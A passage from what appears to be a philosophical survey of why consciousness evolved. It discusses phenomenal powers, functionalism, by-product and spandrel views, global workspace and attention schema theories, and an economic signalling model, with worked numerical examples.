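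Mørch thinks the feeling must be more than the urge, because Maya could work out the effects of pain from how it feels, but someone who knew only its effects could not work out how it feels. Many physicalists accept that knowing how pain feels is different from knowing its effects, but deny that the two are knowledge of different facts.

The phenomenal powers view may not fit physicalism, because physics does not seem to reveal any quality whose effects could be predicted from a single experience of it. Mørch therefore suggests combining her view with Russellian monism, on which physics describes only what things do, and their inner nature is experience or something like it. Pain could then move an animal without adding any force to those physicists measure, which might also avoid Kim's problem of too many causes.

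Even then, selection would act only on what an animal did. If some unfelt inner nature could produce the same behaviour, selection would not favour pain over it. Mørch's view could explain why pain goes with damage in animals that feel pain, which is the question she set out to answer, but not why any animal feels pain.

Zietsch rejects phenomenal powers and proposes that people learn the match between how sensations feel and what is good or bad for them as they develop. When a sensation regularly comes with something harmful, the person comes to interpret the sensation itself as bad. Most colours stay fairly neutral because they are not reliably paired with rewards or threats. This proposal does not need a separate adaptation to explain why each sensation feels good or bad. But a newborn baby cries when a nurse pricks its heel, which suggests that some unpleasantness is unlearned, unless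 the baby cries without feeling anything bad. A critic can also ask why learning that a sensation signals harm should make it feel bad rather than good.

### Can a functionalist explain the match?

Analytic functionalists hold that the meaning of the word "pain" includes what pain does. If pain is by definition a state that makes creatures try to escape its cause, animals that feel pain when they eat will starve, and selection will favour those that feel pain when they are burnt. Mørch agrees that this makes the match between pain and harm almost certain. But she objects that if this definition were right, nobody who understood the word "pain" would find the match puzzling. People do find it puzzling, so she thinks the definition leaves something out.

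This objection has some force, but people can fail to notice what follows from their own concepts. Philosophers took a long time to agree on the logic of words as ordinary as "all" and "some". Mørch anticipates this kind of reply and answers that such a simple truth about pain shouldn't be so hard to find. She accepts that a convincing functionalist analysis would undermine her argument.

Other functionalists say that science discovers what pain is, as it discovered what water is. For them, the second row of the table may only be the first row with the labels changed. Suppose one robot records damage as −1 and avoids whatever lowers its score, while another records damage as +1 and avoids whatever raises its score. It would be a mistake to say that the second robot likes damage, because its +1 has the same causes and effects as the first robot's −1. A programmer could rewrite either robot's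 code to match the other's without changing what it does. If unpleasantness is the role that a state plays in learning and choice, an animal that pulled its paw out of the fire because of a state with that role would be having an unpleasant experience, whatever we called it.

This explanation is also more general than a list of separate identities for burns, hunger and so on, because a single claim about unpleasantness covers them all. An epiphenomenalist can predict the same facts with a single law that whatever plays this role produces an unpleasant feeling. But the epiphenomenalist then needs a brain state that causes the behaviour, a feeling that has no effects, and a law to connect them, while the functionalist needs only the state and its role. Functionalism therefore explains the evidence James collected as well as epiphenomenalism does, with fewer assumptions.

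Functionalism doesn't clearly do better than the phenomenal powers view. Functionalists and Mørch agree that the case in the second row is impossible. Mørch thinks the way pain feels rules it out, while functionalists think this follows from what pain is. Her explanation may seem more satisfying, but it requires qualities that physics probably can't describe.

Many people will still feel sure they can imagine enjoying a burn while their hand pulls away. Some physicalists say this is because we think about our own pain in a special way, by having it or remembering it, and we learn nothing about the brain by thinking this way. The feeling and its role would then seem separate even if they were the same. Mørch reports that Chalmers thinks this only raises the question of why we have concepts of that kind, which physicalists would also have to explain.

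## Could consciousness be a by-product of something that was selected?

Penrose reasoned that since consciousness evolved, it must help the animals that have it. Butterfield objected in 1990 that this doesn't follow. A trait can spread because it always comes with something useful, as long as it does little harm itself. If consciousness spread this way, natural selection never favoured consciousness itself, so there is no selective advantage to explain. Penrose's answer, that understanding requires consciousness, is a separate reason to think consciousness is useful, but it doesn't show that consciousness must be useful because it evolved.

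### The weight of a polar bear's coat

Butterfield drew on an example from Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson, who later developed program explanation with Pettit, was then defending the view that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. One objection, based on Darwin's theory, was that these qualities must have evolved, since humans have them and the earliest living things did not, and that they could hardly have helped anyone survive if they had no effects.

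Jackson replied that Darwin's theory predicts only that an evolved trait will either help survival or be a by-product of something that does. Polar bears, for example, have thick coats because warmth helps them survive in the Arctic. A thick coat is also heavy, which slows the bear down, but bears had no way to grow a warm coat without the weight, and the warmth helped more than the weight hurt. Jackson thought that felt qualities were by-products of useful brain processes.

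The example proves Butterfield's point but gives less support to Jackson's own view. The coat's weight has many effects, such as tiring the bear, whereas Jackson needed a by-product with no physical effects. We also know that warm coats are heavy because thicker fur contains more material, but nobody can yet explain why a brain that guides an animal well must come with experience. Jackson thought that evolution explained this ignorance too, because understanding such things never helped our ancestors survive. But astronomers have come to understand the insides of stars, even though that knowledge never helped our ancestors survive either.

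Jackson believed in non-physical qualities mainly because of an intuition about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. It seems that she would learn something new about the world when she first saw red. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson later called this intuition mistaken, but the point about the coat doesn't depend on it.

### Spandrels and accidents

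*Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini, 2015) sets out the by-product view in more detail. (This is not the Robinson who wrote about James.) In architecture, spandrels are the curved surfaces that fill the space between arches below a dome. A dome on arches has to have them, though artists have decorated some so richly that they look designed for paintings. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word in 1979 for by-products of evolution. One example is the blind spot in the human eye, which does nothing useful and exists because the optic nerve leaves the eye through a hole in the retina.

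The claim that consciousness is an adaptation can mean two things. The strong version is that some mental processes are impossible without consciousness in any creature or machine. Defending it requires showing that no unconscious machine could ever carry out those processes, which is hard when machines already do so much that people do consciously. The weak version is that animals on Earth happen to use consciousness to do certain things that other creatures might do without it. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini compare this to DNA. Organisms elsewhere might reproduce using some other molecule, but the ones here need DNA.

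If neither reading is right, consciousness may be a by-product or an accident. An accidental trait spreads by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. For instance, a volcano might kill most of the striped animals in a population because they happened to be grazing on its slopes. Plain coats would then become more common, even though stripes had never been a handicap. If consciousness spread by drift, it might not have reached everyone, and some people could be living successful lives without experiencing anything.

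By-products can be necessary or accidental. Suppose a species evolves useful horns whose white colour attracts predators. If the animals can only make horns out of white material, the colour will last as long as the horns do more good than the colour does harm. If the colour can vary separately, animals with darker horns will leave more offspring and the white will eventually disappear. So a harmful by-product can survive for long only if evolution can't separate it from the useful trait. Experience seems to have existed for a long time, so either it does no serious harm or evolution can't produce useful brains without it.

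Robinson, Maley and Piccinini don't want "by-product" to become a label for anything biologists can't explain. They propose three conditions:

1. The trait must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it.
2. It must not have both an obvious advantage and a plausible route by which selection could have produced it.
3. There should be at least a hypothesis about what it is a by-product of.

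They think consciousness meets all three. They hypothesize that a brain with enough closely connected parts, or one that processes information in a certain way, produces experience as a matter of natural law. This is still very vague, and the cerebellum suggests that a large number of neurons isn't enough.

### Complex traits whose use nobody knows

The second condition is also easy to meet through ignorance. Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, discuss the lateral line, a system of channels and small sense organs along the side of a fish. Biologists inferred that it was an adaptation before they knew what it did, because it has many precisely arranged parts and takes energy to build. They later found that it detects currents and the pressure waves from moving objects, which helps fish find prey. Such a system tends to decay when it stops being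 useful. Some hagfish, which spend much of their time buried in clay or silt, have lost the lateral line completely. Some of their relatives, which seem to burrow less, still have a vestige of it.

Nichols and Grantham argue that experience has a similar structure. A person can be aware of a toothache, a couch and some roses in a single experience, so something must bring together information from different sources. Brain damage can block one source and leave the others working. For example, people with blindsight still hear normally. Patients with a similar condition affecting touch say they feel nothing when something touches their hand, but they can guess accurately about the touch. Nichols and Grantham infer that many separate channels feed a single system for experience. Such channels take energy to maintain, so they would have decayed if the system did nothing. This argument doesn't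 depend on knowing what experience is for.

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reply that the brain might combine the information unconsciously, and that experience might merely accompany the result. The complexity would then belong to the unconscious process. The evidence can't exclude this, because it comes from patients' reports, which depend on access. Channels that fed a system for reasoning and report would produce the same findings. *Is Phenomenal Consciousness a Complex Structure?*, a reply to Nichols and Grantham, makes the related objection that they haven't shown experience to be a complex system, and suggests that they might do better to reject Block's distinction between experience and access. Many functionalists would gladly reject it, but a by-product theorist who thinks that one can occur without the other would not.

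Mikhalevich doubts that anyone can yet say how complex experience is or how many resources it requires. Theories that describe it as complex may be false, or may describe brain processes that only accompany it. She suggests that experience may seem complex partly because the debate about it is complex, and partly because people assume that human minds must be the most sophisticated product of evolution. A similar assumption once led scientists to underestimate birds, whose brains lack a mammal-like cortex, but crows and parrots turned out to be capable of sophisticated thinking. Biologists recognised the lateral line as an adaptation before they knew its function, but they could at least see its parts.

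### Valence and blue feathers

Several recent theories hold that valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state, guides animals towards useful actions. According to Mikhalevich, if these theories are right, selection favoured valence, but experience is an adaptation only if it is part of the same trait. Otherwise, selection favoured the badness of hunger, for example, and the feeling of hunger was a by-product.

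Biologists have no agreed rule for dividing an animal into traits. For the sake of argument, Mikhalevich adopts the rule that features belong to one trait if selection favoured them for the same function. The lens and the retina, for example, belong to one trait because both evolved for vision. Under this rule, whether experience belongs to the same trait as valence depends on whether experience contributes to what valence does.

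On hedonic accounts, valence is a felt quality, so an animal can't have valence without feeling something. The philosopher Peter Carruthers prefers to treat valence as the brain's representation of how good or bad something is for the animal, which could exist without the animal feeling anything. The difference matters for snails, slugs and other gastropods, some of which have a circuit that marks incoming signals as rewarding or aversive and steers the animal accordingly. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. If the circuit does have valence and the hedonic account is right, these animals feel something.

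People can be irritable for hours without realising it, but they may still feel the irritability, so human moods don't settle the matter.

If Carruthers is right, anyone who calls experience an adaptation has more to show, because valence might cause experience only as a by-product, or the two might work together in learning and decisions. Mikhalevich argues that even the hedonic account might not be enough. If a quirk of development made every feather on every bird blue, blueness would be a property of all wings but not part of the adaptation for flight, because birds with feathers of another colour would fly just as well. Similarly, experience might be a property of every state with valence and still contribute nothing to what valence does.

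This comparison works against the claim that states with valence always happen to be felt. It is less effective against the view that the badness of pain is nothing but how it feels. On that view, a pain without its feel would have no badness to produce any effects, whereas a feather without its blue is still a feather.

### By-products that do something

A trait that brings no advantage can still have effects. The brain's pinkish-grey colour, in an example from Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, affects how it reflects light, although selection never favoured brains for being that colour. Polger and Flanagan (2002), in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, likewise treat the question of whether dreams are adaptations separately from the question of whether they have effects. A nightmare might be a by-product of sleep and still make someone afraid to go back to bed. The main possibilities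 for experience are as follows:

| Possibility | Does experience have effects? | Why did it spread? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Yes | One of its effects helped | The warmth of the bear's coat |
| By-product without effects | No | It came with something useful | No clear biological example |
| By-product with effects | Yes | It came with something useful | The weight of the bear's coat |
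| By-product with a new use | Yes | It came with something useful, and later helped too | A spandrel that an artist has painted |
| Accident | Possibly | Chance | Plain coats after the volcano |

If experience has effects that don't matter for survival, an unconscious creature could feed, mate and raise its young as well as we do but behave differently in other ways. For example, it might never talk about how sunsets look. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini count this as a new kind of zombie, one that matches us only in behaviour that helps survival and reproduction.

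A by-product can also acquire a use. Gould thought that reading began as a by-product of large, complex brains, and it is now very useful. Biologists call a trait that has taken on a new function an exaptation. Mikhalevich suggests that experience might have begun as a by-product of valence and later helped animals make complicated decisions. This would be impossible if experience had no effects. Penrose's question would also apply to this later stage, because we would have to explain what experience added to those decisions.

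Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, propose almost the reverse order. They think selection first favoured pleasant and unpleasant feelings as signals of what was good or bad for an animal. Animals then began to pursue pleasant feelings for their own sake, even when this did them no good. Sweetness once led our ancestors to scarce energy, and now leads people to eat too much sugar. Moncoucy and colleagues deny that experience is a by-product, because people pursue the pleasure and not the stimulation of their opioid receptors. But this describes how people think about their goal, and someone can want a glass of water without thinking about H<sub>2</sub>O, even though water is H<sub>2</sub>O. An epiphenomenalist can also still say that brain activity causes all the pursuing.

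### The evidence a by-product explanation needs

According to Mikhalevich, the philosopher of biology Elisabeth Lloyd has argued that by-product explanations can require more evidence than adaptive ones. To explain men's nipples as a by-product, for example, biologists need to know why selection favoured nipples in women, and that embryos begin to form nipples before male and female bodies develop differently. To explain conscious experience in a similar way, they would have to identify what selection favoured in brains and explain why brains could not develop it without conscious experience.

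Comparing species could help show whether consciousness was selected or is a by-product. Nichols and Grantham describe how biologists used this method to explain the large testes of chimpanzees. Female chimpanzees often mate with several males, so males that produce more sperm have an advantage. Other primates with similar mating habits also have large testes for their size. Applying the method to consciousness would require closely related species that differ in whether they have experience. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a species has experience, and if all vertebrates are conscious, experience may have evolved only once in their history.

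Brain disorders offer weaker evidence against the by-product view. During complex partial seizures, people seem to lose consciousness but may keep driving or playing the piano. They don't seem able to form new plans or make important decisions, which suggests that these require consciousness. But Robinson, Maley and Piccinini point out that the seizure may disrupt both consciousness and the ability to plan, without either loss causing the other.

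Mikhalevich also considers the worry that a by-product explanation would depend too much on historical quirks to predict which other creatures are conscious. Whether this is a problem depends on how experience is linked to the trait that was selected. If a certain organisation can't exist without experience, we can predict experience wherever we find that organisation, even if experience itself brings no advantage.

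### What would it cost a functionalist?

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini argue that some functionalists may have to accept the by-product view. Many functionalists think an unconscious creature could have performed any biological function that a conscious one performs. Selection can't favour a property that makes no difference to biological function, so these functionalists would have to conclude that consciousness is a by-product or an accident. But consciousness could make a difference to biological function in us even if some other creature could perform the same functions without it. Someone who accepts the weak reading of adaptation can therefore agree with both premises and reject the conclusion.

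Their other argument, which relies on Kim's exclusion argument, is that selection could not have favoured experience if higher-level properties cause nothing. But then selection could not have favoured the warmth of a polar bear's coat either, because warmth is also a higher-level property. The argument makes the coat's warmth a by-product, like its weight, so it doesn't show which of the two experience resembles.

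Functionalists can still hold that consciousness is a by-product. Suppose selection favoured brains that could predict what other animals would do, and any brain able to do this also began to predict itself. If experience were this self-prediction, it would be a by-product of social intelligence. It would also be part of the brain's algorithm and have effects of its own, such as leading people to keep diaries. The functionalist would have to give up the claim that selection favoured experience, but could still hold that experience has effects. The view that complex processing gives rise to experience by a law of nature is different, because it treats experience as something additional that the algorithm produces.

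The by-product view creates two problems even for this functionalist. If selection never favoured experience, we can use an animal's way of life only indirectly to judge whether it is conscious, by inferring whether it has the trait that produces experience as a by-product. And if all of experience were a by-product, the match between pain and damage that James pointed out would need another explanation. A functionalist can avoid the second problem by treating only some of experience as a by-product. For example, selection might have favoured the unpleasantness of a burn, while the strange plots of dreams are a by-product of the brain staying active during sleep.

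## What advantage do functional accounts say consciousness gives?

If natural selection favoured at least some experience for what it does, functionalists should be able to say what it does. Fitch and colleagues recall Dennett's complaint that researchers neglect an important question about anything that becomes conscious: "then what happens?" A common answer, that the animal can behave more flexibly, is too vague to explain much. A good answer describes a mechanism, shows how it helps the animal, and explains why an unconscious mechanism wouldn't do just as well.

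The last part, Harnad's challenge, is the hardest. In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, the economists Bidner and Francois give the example of a Venus flytrap. Dread of missing a fly might make it close faster, but a flytrap that always closed as fast as it could would catch just as many flies without using resources to produce feelings.

Functionalists can answer that the mechanism is the experience, or that an unconscious one would have been slower, more costly or harder to evolve.

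### A simple model of a complicated brain

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett described consciousness as the brain's user illusion of itself. Computer designers used the term "user illusion" for a helpful simplification, such as the desktop bin, which lets someone delete a document without knowing that the machine is marking blocks of memory as free. Similarly, a person can notice that they are angry, decide to leave the room and later explain why, without any information about their neurons. A full report on the neurons would be too long and arrive too late to use.

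Sloman's self-monitoring robot benefits in a similar way, because the part that stops the planner needs little information beyond how long the planner has been running and whether it is making progress.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano applies the idea to attention, by which the brain processes some signals more deeply at the expense of others. The brain already uses a rough model of the body, the body schema, to control movement. Graziano proposes that it also has an attention schema, a rough model of its own attention. In engineering, a controller usually works better with a model of the thing it controls. With an attention schema, an animal could keep its attention on a rustle in the grass when a bird flew past. It could also use the same kind of model to predict what a rival had noticed and would do next.

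Andrew Wilterson and Graziano showed in 2021 how such a model can help. They trained an artificial agent to catch a falling ball that it could see clearly only through a small, movable window. The agent did much better when it also received a simple representation of where the window was.

Few people would say that this agent felt anything, so why should an attention schema involve experience in humans? Graziano answers that the schema leaves out the competition between neurons. It describes attention as something more mysterious, an inner awareness that takes hold of things. People who rely on this description will sincerely say they have such an awareness. Like Dennett, he thinks this leaves nothing further to explain.

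Natural selection could favour a simplified model of attention because it takes less time and energy than a detailed one. The simplification also explains why we learn so little about the brain through introspection. But a critic can accept that the brain has such a model and still ask why a burn hurts.

### One message for many processes

A person who smells gas while cooking can turn off the hob, open a window, warn the family and remember that the boiler was making a noise yesterday. The smell has to reach the parts of the brain responsible for movement, speech, planning and memory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) that consciousness makes this possible through a global workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later developed a version based on neurons with long-range connections. It works roughly as follows:

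1. Many specialised processes run at the same time, unconsciously.
2. Their results compete, and a result has a better chance if its signal is strong or it matters to what the person is doing.
3. The winner suppresses its rivals, and the long-range connections keep it active.
4. The workspace broadcasts it to the other processes, each of which can use it.

One possible advantage of a shared workspace is that it needs fewer connections. Connecting 100 processes to a workspace takes only 100 links, while connecting each process directly to every other would take 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950. An animal can also combine information in ways it did not specifically evolve to, since any process can use whatever is in the workspace. The disadvantage is that the workspace can broadcast only one thing at a time.

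That limitation may be useful. Fitch and colleagues describe Fitch's proposal that the brain broadcasts each decision to act so that the relevant circuits can later assign credit or blame. For example, a child might reach for a nettle while chewing a biscuit and watching a dog. When the sting comes, the child's brain will link it to reaching for the plant if its circuits have a record that this was the latest decision.

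According to Dehaene, the broadcast feels like something because being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. But global broadcast is very close to what Block meant by access consciousness, and nobody doubts that access is useful. An office mailing list also sends one message to many recipients. Workspace theorists can reply that the list has no competition between messages and nothing that keeps the winner active, but a programmer could add both without obviously making the list conscious. So the theory explains well why selection favoured access, but it explains why selection favoured experience only if experience and access are the same thing.

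### Learning about new combinations

A honeybee can learn that a blue flower with a certain scent contains nectar, although neither the colour nor the scent alone is a reliable sign. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call an open-ended version of this ability unlimited associative learning. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they argue that it marks the evolutionary transition to minimal consciousness.

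An animal with limited associative learning can connect a simple signal, such as a touch, with food or harm. With unlimited associative learning, it can also learn new combinations of features and new sequences of actions. It can build on what it has learned, for instance by responding to a sound that predicts a blue flower it has learned to value, and can change its behaviour if the flower stops being valuable. Each feature that can be present or absent doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten features give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Evolution could hardly provide a separate reflex for each combination, especially when their meanings change from place to place.

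According to Fitch and colleagues, Ginsburg and Jablonka think this kind of learning first appeared in the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, and evolved several times. They find it in all vertebrates, some arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses. They also argue that animals with goals and desires began to shape the evolution of other species. For example, when birds learn to recognise moths, moths that look like bark have an advantage.

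Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness; they don't claim that experience is an extra ingredient in it. An animal that can learn this way has to combine features into a single object, retain them for a while, judge whether the outcome was good or bad, and distinguish itself from its surroundings. They think a system with all these capacities working together has minimal consciousness. If they are right, selection for better learning would also have been selection for experience.

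The step from the capacities to experience needs more support. Machine-learning programs learn from combinations of features, and many people doubt that these programs feel anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka could reply that such learning may be a reliable marker of experience in animals, which have similar nerve cells and a shared history, but not in computers. They would then have to say what matters besides the learning. Lars Chittka and colleagues, who study insects, doubt that the function of consciousness is tied to associative learning, though they accept that felt emotions can improve such learning.

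### A common currency for competing needs

Animals often can't satisfy all their needs at once. A thirsty gazelle may smell a lion near the waterhole. The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that pleasure and displeasure act as a common currency for such decisions, which lets the animal compare needs as different as water and safety.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the currency would work. The smell of lion makes going to the water worth −5. In the morning the gazelle is slightly thirsty, so staying in the bushes is worth −3. By evening it is very thirsty, and staying is worth −8. Fresh grass beside the water would add 3 to the value of going.

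| Situation | Go to the water | Stay in the bushes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | −5 | −3 | Stay |
| Morning, with fresh grass by the water | −5 + 3 = −2 | −3 | Go |
| Evening | −5 | −8 | Go |

A fixed rule such as "avoid lions" would be wrong by evening, when the gazelle might die of thirst. A separate rule for each pair of needs would soon become unmanageable, since ten needs form 45 pairs. With a common currency, the brain only has to value each need on the same scale and add up the values. It can also account for a new need, such as shade, without changing how it handles the others.

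*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) examines whether behaviour like this is evidence that an animal has experiences such as pain. Such evidence has helped change opinion about crabs and insects. But a trade-off alone can't be enough, because bacteria make simple ones when they move through water containing both food and poison. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, makes them too.

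Brown and Birch think what matters is how flexibly the animal decides. A hermit crab that finds another shell must choose whether to leave its own, and whether to fight if the new one is occupied. Its choice depends on the circumstances in ways that suggest it weighs them on a common scale. The worm's choices are relatively inflexible, and Brown and Birch think such choices don't require experience.

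A common scale still doesn't have to be felt. A robot could store the numbers in the table and choose the larger one. In *On Valence*, Carruthers contrasts his view that valence represents value with a rival theory that valence is a command about an experience, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!" Values can be higher or lower and commands can be more or less urgent, so either could settle the gazelle's choice, and neither obviously has to be felt.

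Someone who thinks feeling is essential could say that an animal might ignore a mere number. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has similarly argued that sensations have to matter to the individual, or it could easily overlook them. Pain is hard to ignore, but a designer can also make a number hard to ignore by giving it priority over everything else the robot is doing.

Colin Klein (not the Klein who wrote about James) and Andrew Barron have a more detailed version of the currency theory for insects. They propose that an insect's brain estimates the value of each available action, selects one, and revises the estimate based on the outcome. They call the stage at which the values become comparable a "phenomenal interface". According to Fitch and colleagues, Klein and Barron don't think that every system that moves about and selects actions is conscious, because it matters how the system does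 it. This excludes most robots, but it means that the benefits of choosing well can't by themselves explain why selection favoured experience. Klein and Barron would also have to show that the insect's way of choosing was better, or easier to evolve, than an unfelt one.

### Understanding and coordinating with others

Humphrey had earlier argued, in *The Inner Eye* (1986), that experience has a social use because people understand one another partly by looking into their own minds. Someone who has been jealous can guess what a jealous friend will do, without working out a theory of jealousy from behaviour alone. This ability would have been very useful to ancestors who lived in groups and depended on one another.

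An unconscious brain might also predict what a friend will do by running its own decision-making system on the friend's situation and observing the result. Humphrey's account therefore explains the advantage of consciousness only if this kind of self-observation is the same thing as experience, or if there is a reason to think it works better when felt. The account also covers only animals that use their own minds to predict others, but pain presumably helps solitary animals too.

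Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller propose an older social function. They suggest that when animals became more mobile and less predictable in the Cambrian, those that lived in groups had to pay closer attention to one another. Feeling bad when separated and good when back with the group would have helped them stay together. As Fitch and colleagues explain, Andrews and Miller leave open how feelings first arose and ask what they were then selected for. Their evidence includes the close connections in the brain between emotion and social thinking. But coordination alone is weak evidence of feeling. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds produced realistic flocks by making each simulated bird avoid collisions with its neighbours, match their direction and speed, and move towards the middle of the group.

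#### An inner life as a code

Bidner and Francois (2025), in *Why Are We Conscious?*, suggest that experience helps people find trustworthy partners. Cooperators would do well if they could recognise one another, but a simple badge, such as a green beard, wouldn't work for long because selection would favour free riders who also had it. The signal has to be harder for a free rider to produce than for a cooperator.

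Descriptions of one's inner life might be such a signal. In one of their examples, a cooperator sees red when someone cheats them and also when someone cheats a stranger. A free rider sees red only in the first case. The cooperator can answer questions about this by reporting what they experience, while the free rider has to learn what a cooperator would say. The economic model makes these assumptions:

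- People work in pairs, and each person is either a cooperator or a free rider. How much they produce depends only on which types are in the pair.
- A brain state determines what a person does and, separately, which experience they have. People differ in how many kinds of experience they can have, from none upwards.
- Cooperators and free riders have different experiences in some of the same situations, but nobody can observe another person's experience.
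- People describe their inner lives to attract partners, and each pairs at random with someone who gives the same kind of description.
- An honest description costs nothing. Faking one has a cost, which is higher when the inner life is richer.
- Having experiences also has a biological cost, which rises with the number of kinds.

An example with invented numbers shows how experience could spread. The table gives what one person gains from working with each type of partner.

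| | Partner is a cooperator | Partner is a free rider |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gains | 5 | 1 |
| Free rider gains | 8 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A free rider always does better than a cooperator would with the same partner, but two cooperators do better than two free riders. Without experience, nobody can tell the types apart, so cooperators die out and everyone ends up with a payoff of 2.

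Now give everyone a very simple inner life that costs 2 to fake. Let *p* be the chance that someone who describes a cooperator's inner life really is a cooperator. A cooperator can expect 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. A free rider who pretends can expect 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 2, or 6*p*. The population settles where the two do equally well:

*1 + 4p = 6p, so p = 0.5*

Pretenders do better and increase if cooperators become more common than this, while cooperators do better if they become rarer. At *p* = 0.5 everyone gains 3 instead of 2. If experience lowers fitness by 0.2, people with this simple inner life still have a fitness of 2.8, so they replace people who have none.

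Richer inner lives are harder to fake, which raises the share of cooperators. In the next table, which continues the example, both costs rise at each level.

| Kinds of experience | Cost of faking | Share of cooperators | Gain after any faking cost | Biological cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 70% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
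| 3 | 3 | 100% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 100% | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

Evolution stops at three kinds of experience because no free riders remain to be excluded, so a fourth kind would add a disadvantage and no benefit.

Bidner and Francois prove that inner lives can evolve beyond the simplest level only if two conditions hold. First, replacing a free-riding partner with a cooperating one must benefit a free rider more than a cooperator. Otherwise one of the two types disappears and evolution stops. In this example, the free rider gains 8 − 2 = 6 and the cooperator gains 5 − 1 = 4. Second, faking the simplest inner life must impose a moderate burden, between 1.6 and 3 in this example. Below 1.6, there are so many pretenders that experience isn't worth its biological burden. At 3 or above, the simplest inner life is already enough to drive out the free riders. Meeting both conditions doesn't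 guarantee a rich inner life, which also depends on how fast the two burdens rise.

The model may explain some features of experience. In this model, experience has to be private, because if people could see one another's inner lives, they could identify cooperators without descriptions. It may come in a single stream because people have only one mouth and can describe only one thing at a time. It doesn't matter that nobody can explain what red is like, so long as people can say which situations make them see it.

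But the model treats experiences as labels for brain states, and a brain could mark the same situations with unfelt codes and report those. A free rider would find these codes just as hard to fake. Bidner and Francois accept the usual argument that no function strictly requires experience, and they ask what experience would have to be like if its function were to help cooperators find each other. This is a reasonable question, but answering it doesn't explain why selection favored experiences over unfelt codes.

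In the model, experience has no effect on the behaviour it accompanies, but people later use it to describe themselves, so it must affect what they say. This contradicts epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effect on behaviour at all.

The theory also implies that experience is rare. Bidner and Francois think experience requires cooperation between unrelated individuals and some way of exchanging messages about inner lives, which would seem to exclude many species. If rats or newborn lambs feel pain, the theory can't explain how experience began, though it might still explain why human inner lives became so rich.

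### Could selection have produced access without experience?

In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue that experience has to come before access. They begin with organisms that are attracted to some physical states and repelled by others. A bacterium moves towards glucose without any concept of glucose or sweetness. A multicellular animal has many such attractions and repulsions at once. Bennett and colleagues think qualities such as hunger, thirst and the smell of coffee are patterns among these attractions and repulsions, which the animal learns to distinguish because they affect its survival.

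They use a mathematical theory of learning to explain why selection would favour this. A policy, in their terms, is a statement that constrains what the animal does. Its weakness is the number of more detailed statements compatible with it, plus one for the policy itself. Take three facts that can all be true together: the fruit smells sweet, the fruit is red, and the animal eats it. A statement containing only one of these facts has a weakness of four, because either, both or neither of the others can be added. A statement containing two has a weakness of two. If two policies have given the right results so far, the weaker one is more likely to work in new situations. Animals that prefer weak policies therefore need fewer experiences of success and failure to learn how to survive.

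An animal also has to learn which changes it causes itself. Bennett and colleagues imagine Bob, who has seen Alice wear a raincoat only when it rains. If Bob wants rain and ignores the difference between seeing and causing, he might force her to put the coat on. A fly has a more practical version of the problem. When the image on its eyes shifts, it needs to know whether it has moved or the world has. Bennett and colleagues call the policy that identifies the animal's own effects a first-order self, and claim that experience begins there. The rest of their argument runs roughly as follows:

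1. Access consciousness requires information that the animal could communicate.
2. To communicate, it must predict what others will think it means. This takes a second-order self, a model of how others see it. A raven seems to have one when it pretends to hide food in one place because another raven is watching, then moves the food elsewhere.
3. A second-order self is no use for communication unless the animal can predict the effects of its own actions, which takes a first-order self.
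4. An animal with a first-order self has experience.
5. So access consciousness requires experience.

On this view, a nematode learns but feels nothing, a housefly has experience without access, and cats, dogs and ravens have both. Humans can also be aware that they are aware. Bennett and colleagues conclude that philosophical zombies are impossible.

The first step uses a more demanding idea of access than Block's, which doesn't require communication. A solitary animal could use information to plan a route without predicting what anyone else would think. So even if the argument succeeds, some access in Block's sense might occur without experience.

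The fourth step is more doubtful. Bennett and colleagues argue that a first-order self takes part in everything the animal does, and so provides someone to have the experiences. But a camera with image stabilisation also separates its own shaking from movement in the scene, and nobody thinks that it sees anything. They can reply that the camera has no attractions or repulsions and didn't learn the distinction in order to survive. That difference is real, but they still have to show that when an animal makes this distinction, it must feel like something, because their mathematics shows only what an efficient learner would represent.

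Another argument is that experience is necessary only because of how animals evolved. Reflexes came before planning, and planning uses some of the same brain systems as perception. An animal that imagined a burn might therefore flinch as if the burn were real, and could injure itself just by thinking. It would benefit from a switch that weakened its reflexes while it was imagining. The animal's reasoning would have to control the switch and keep track of its position. On this account, awareness of experience is the information the switch provides, that what the animal perceives is real and happening now. A machine built without reflexes wouldn't need the switch, so it could have any level of intelligence without experience.

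The switch is a plausible solution to a real problem, but it doesn't seem to determine whether there is any experience at all. Imagining a bite of lemon feels like something even though nobody mistakes it for a real one. The switch might explain how people tell imagination from perception, but not why both are felt. And if imagination can be felt, a machine's lack of reflexes is not enough to show that it would feel nothing.

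### A controller or a living body?

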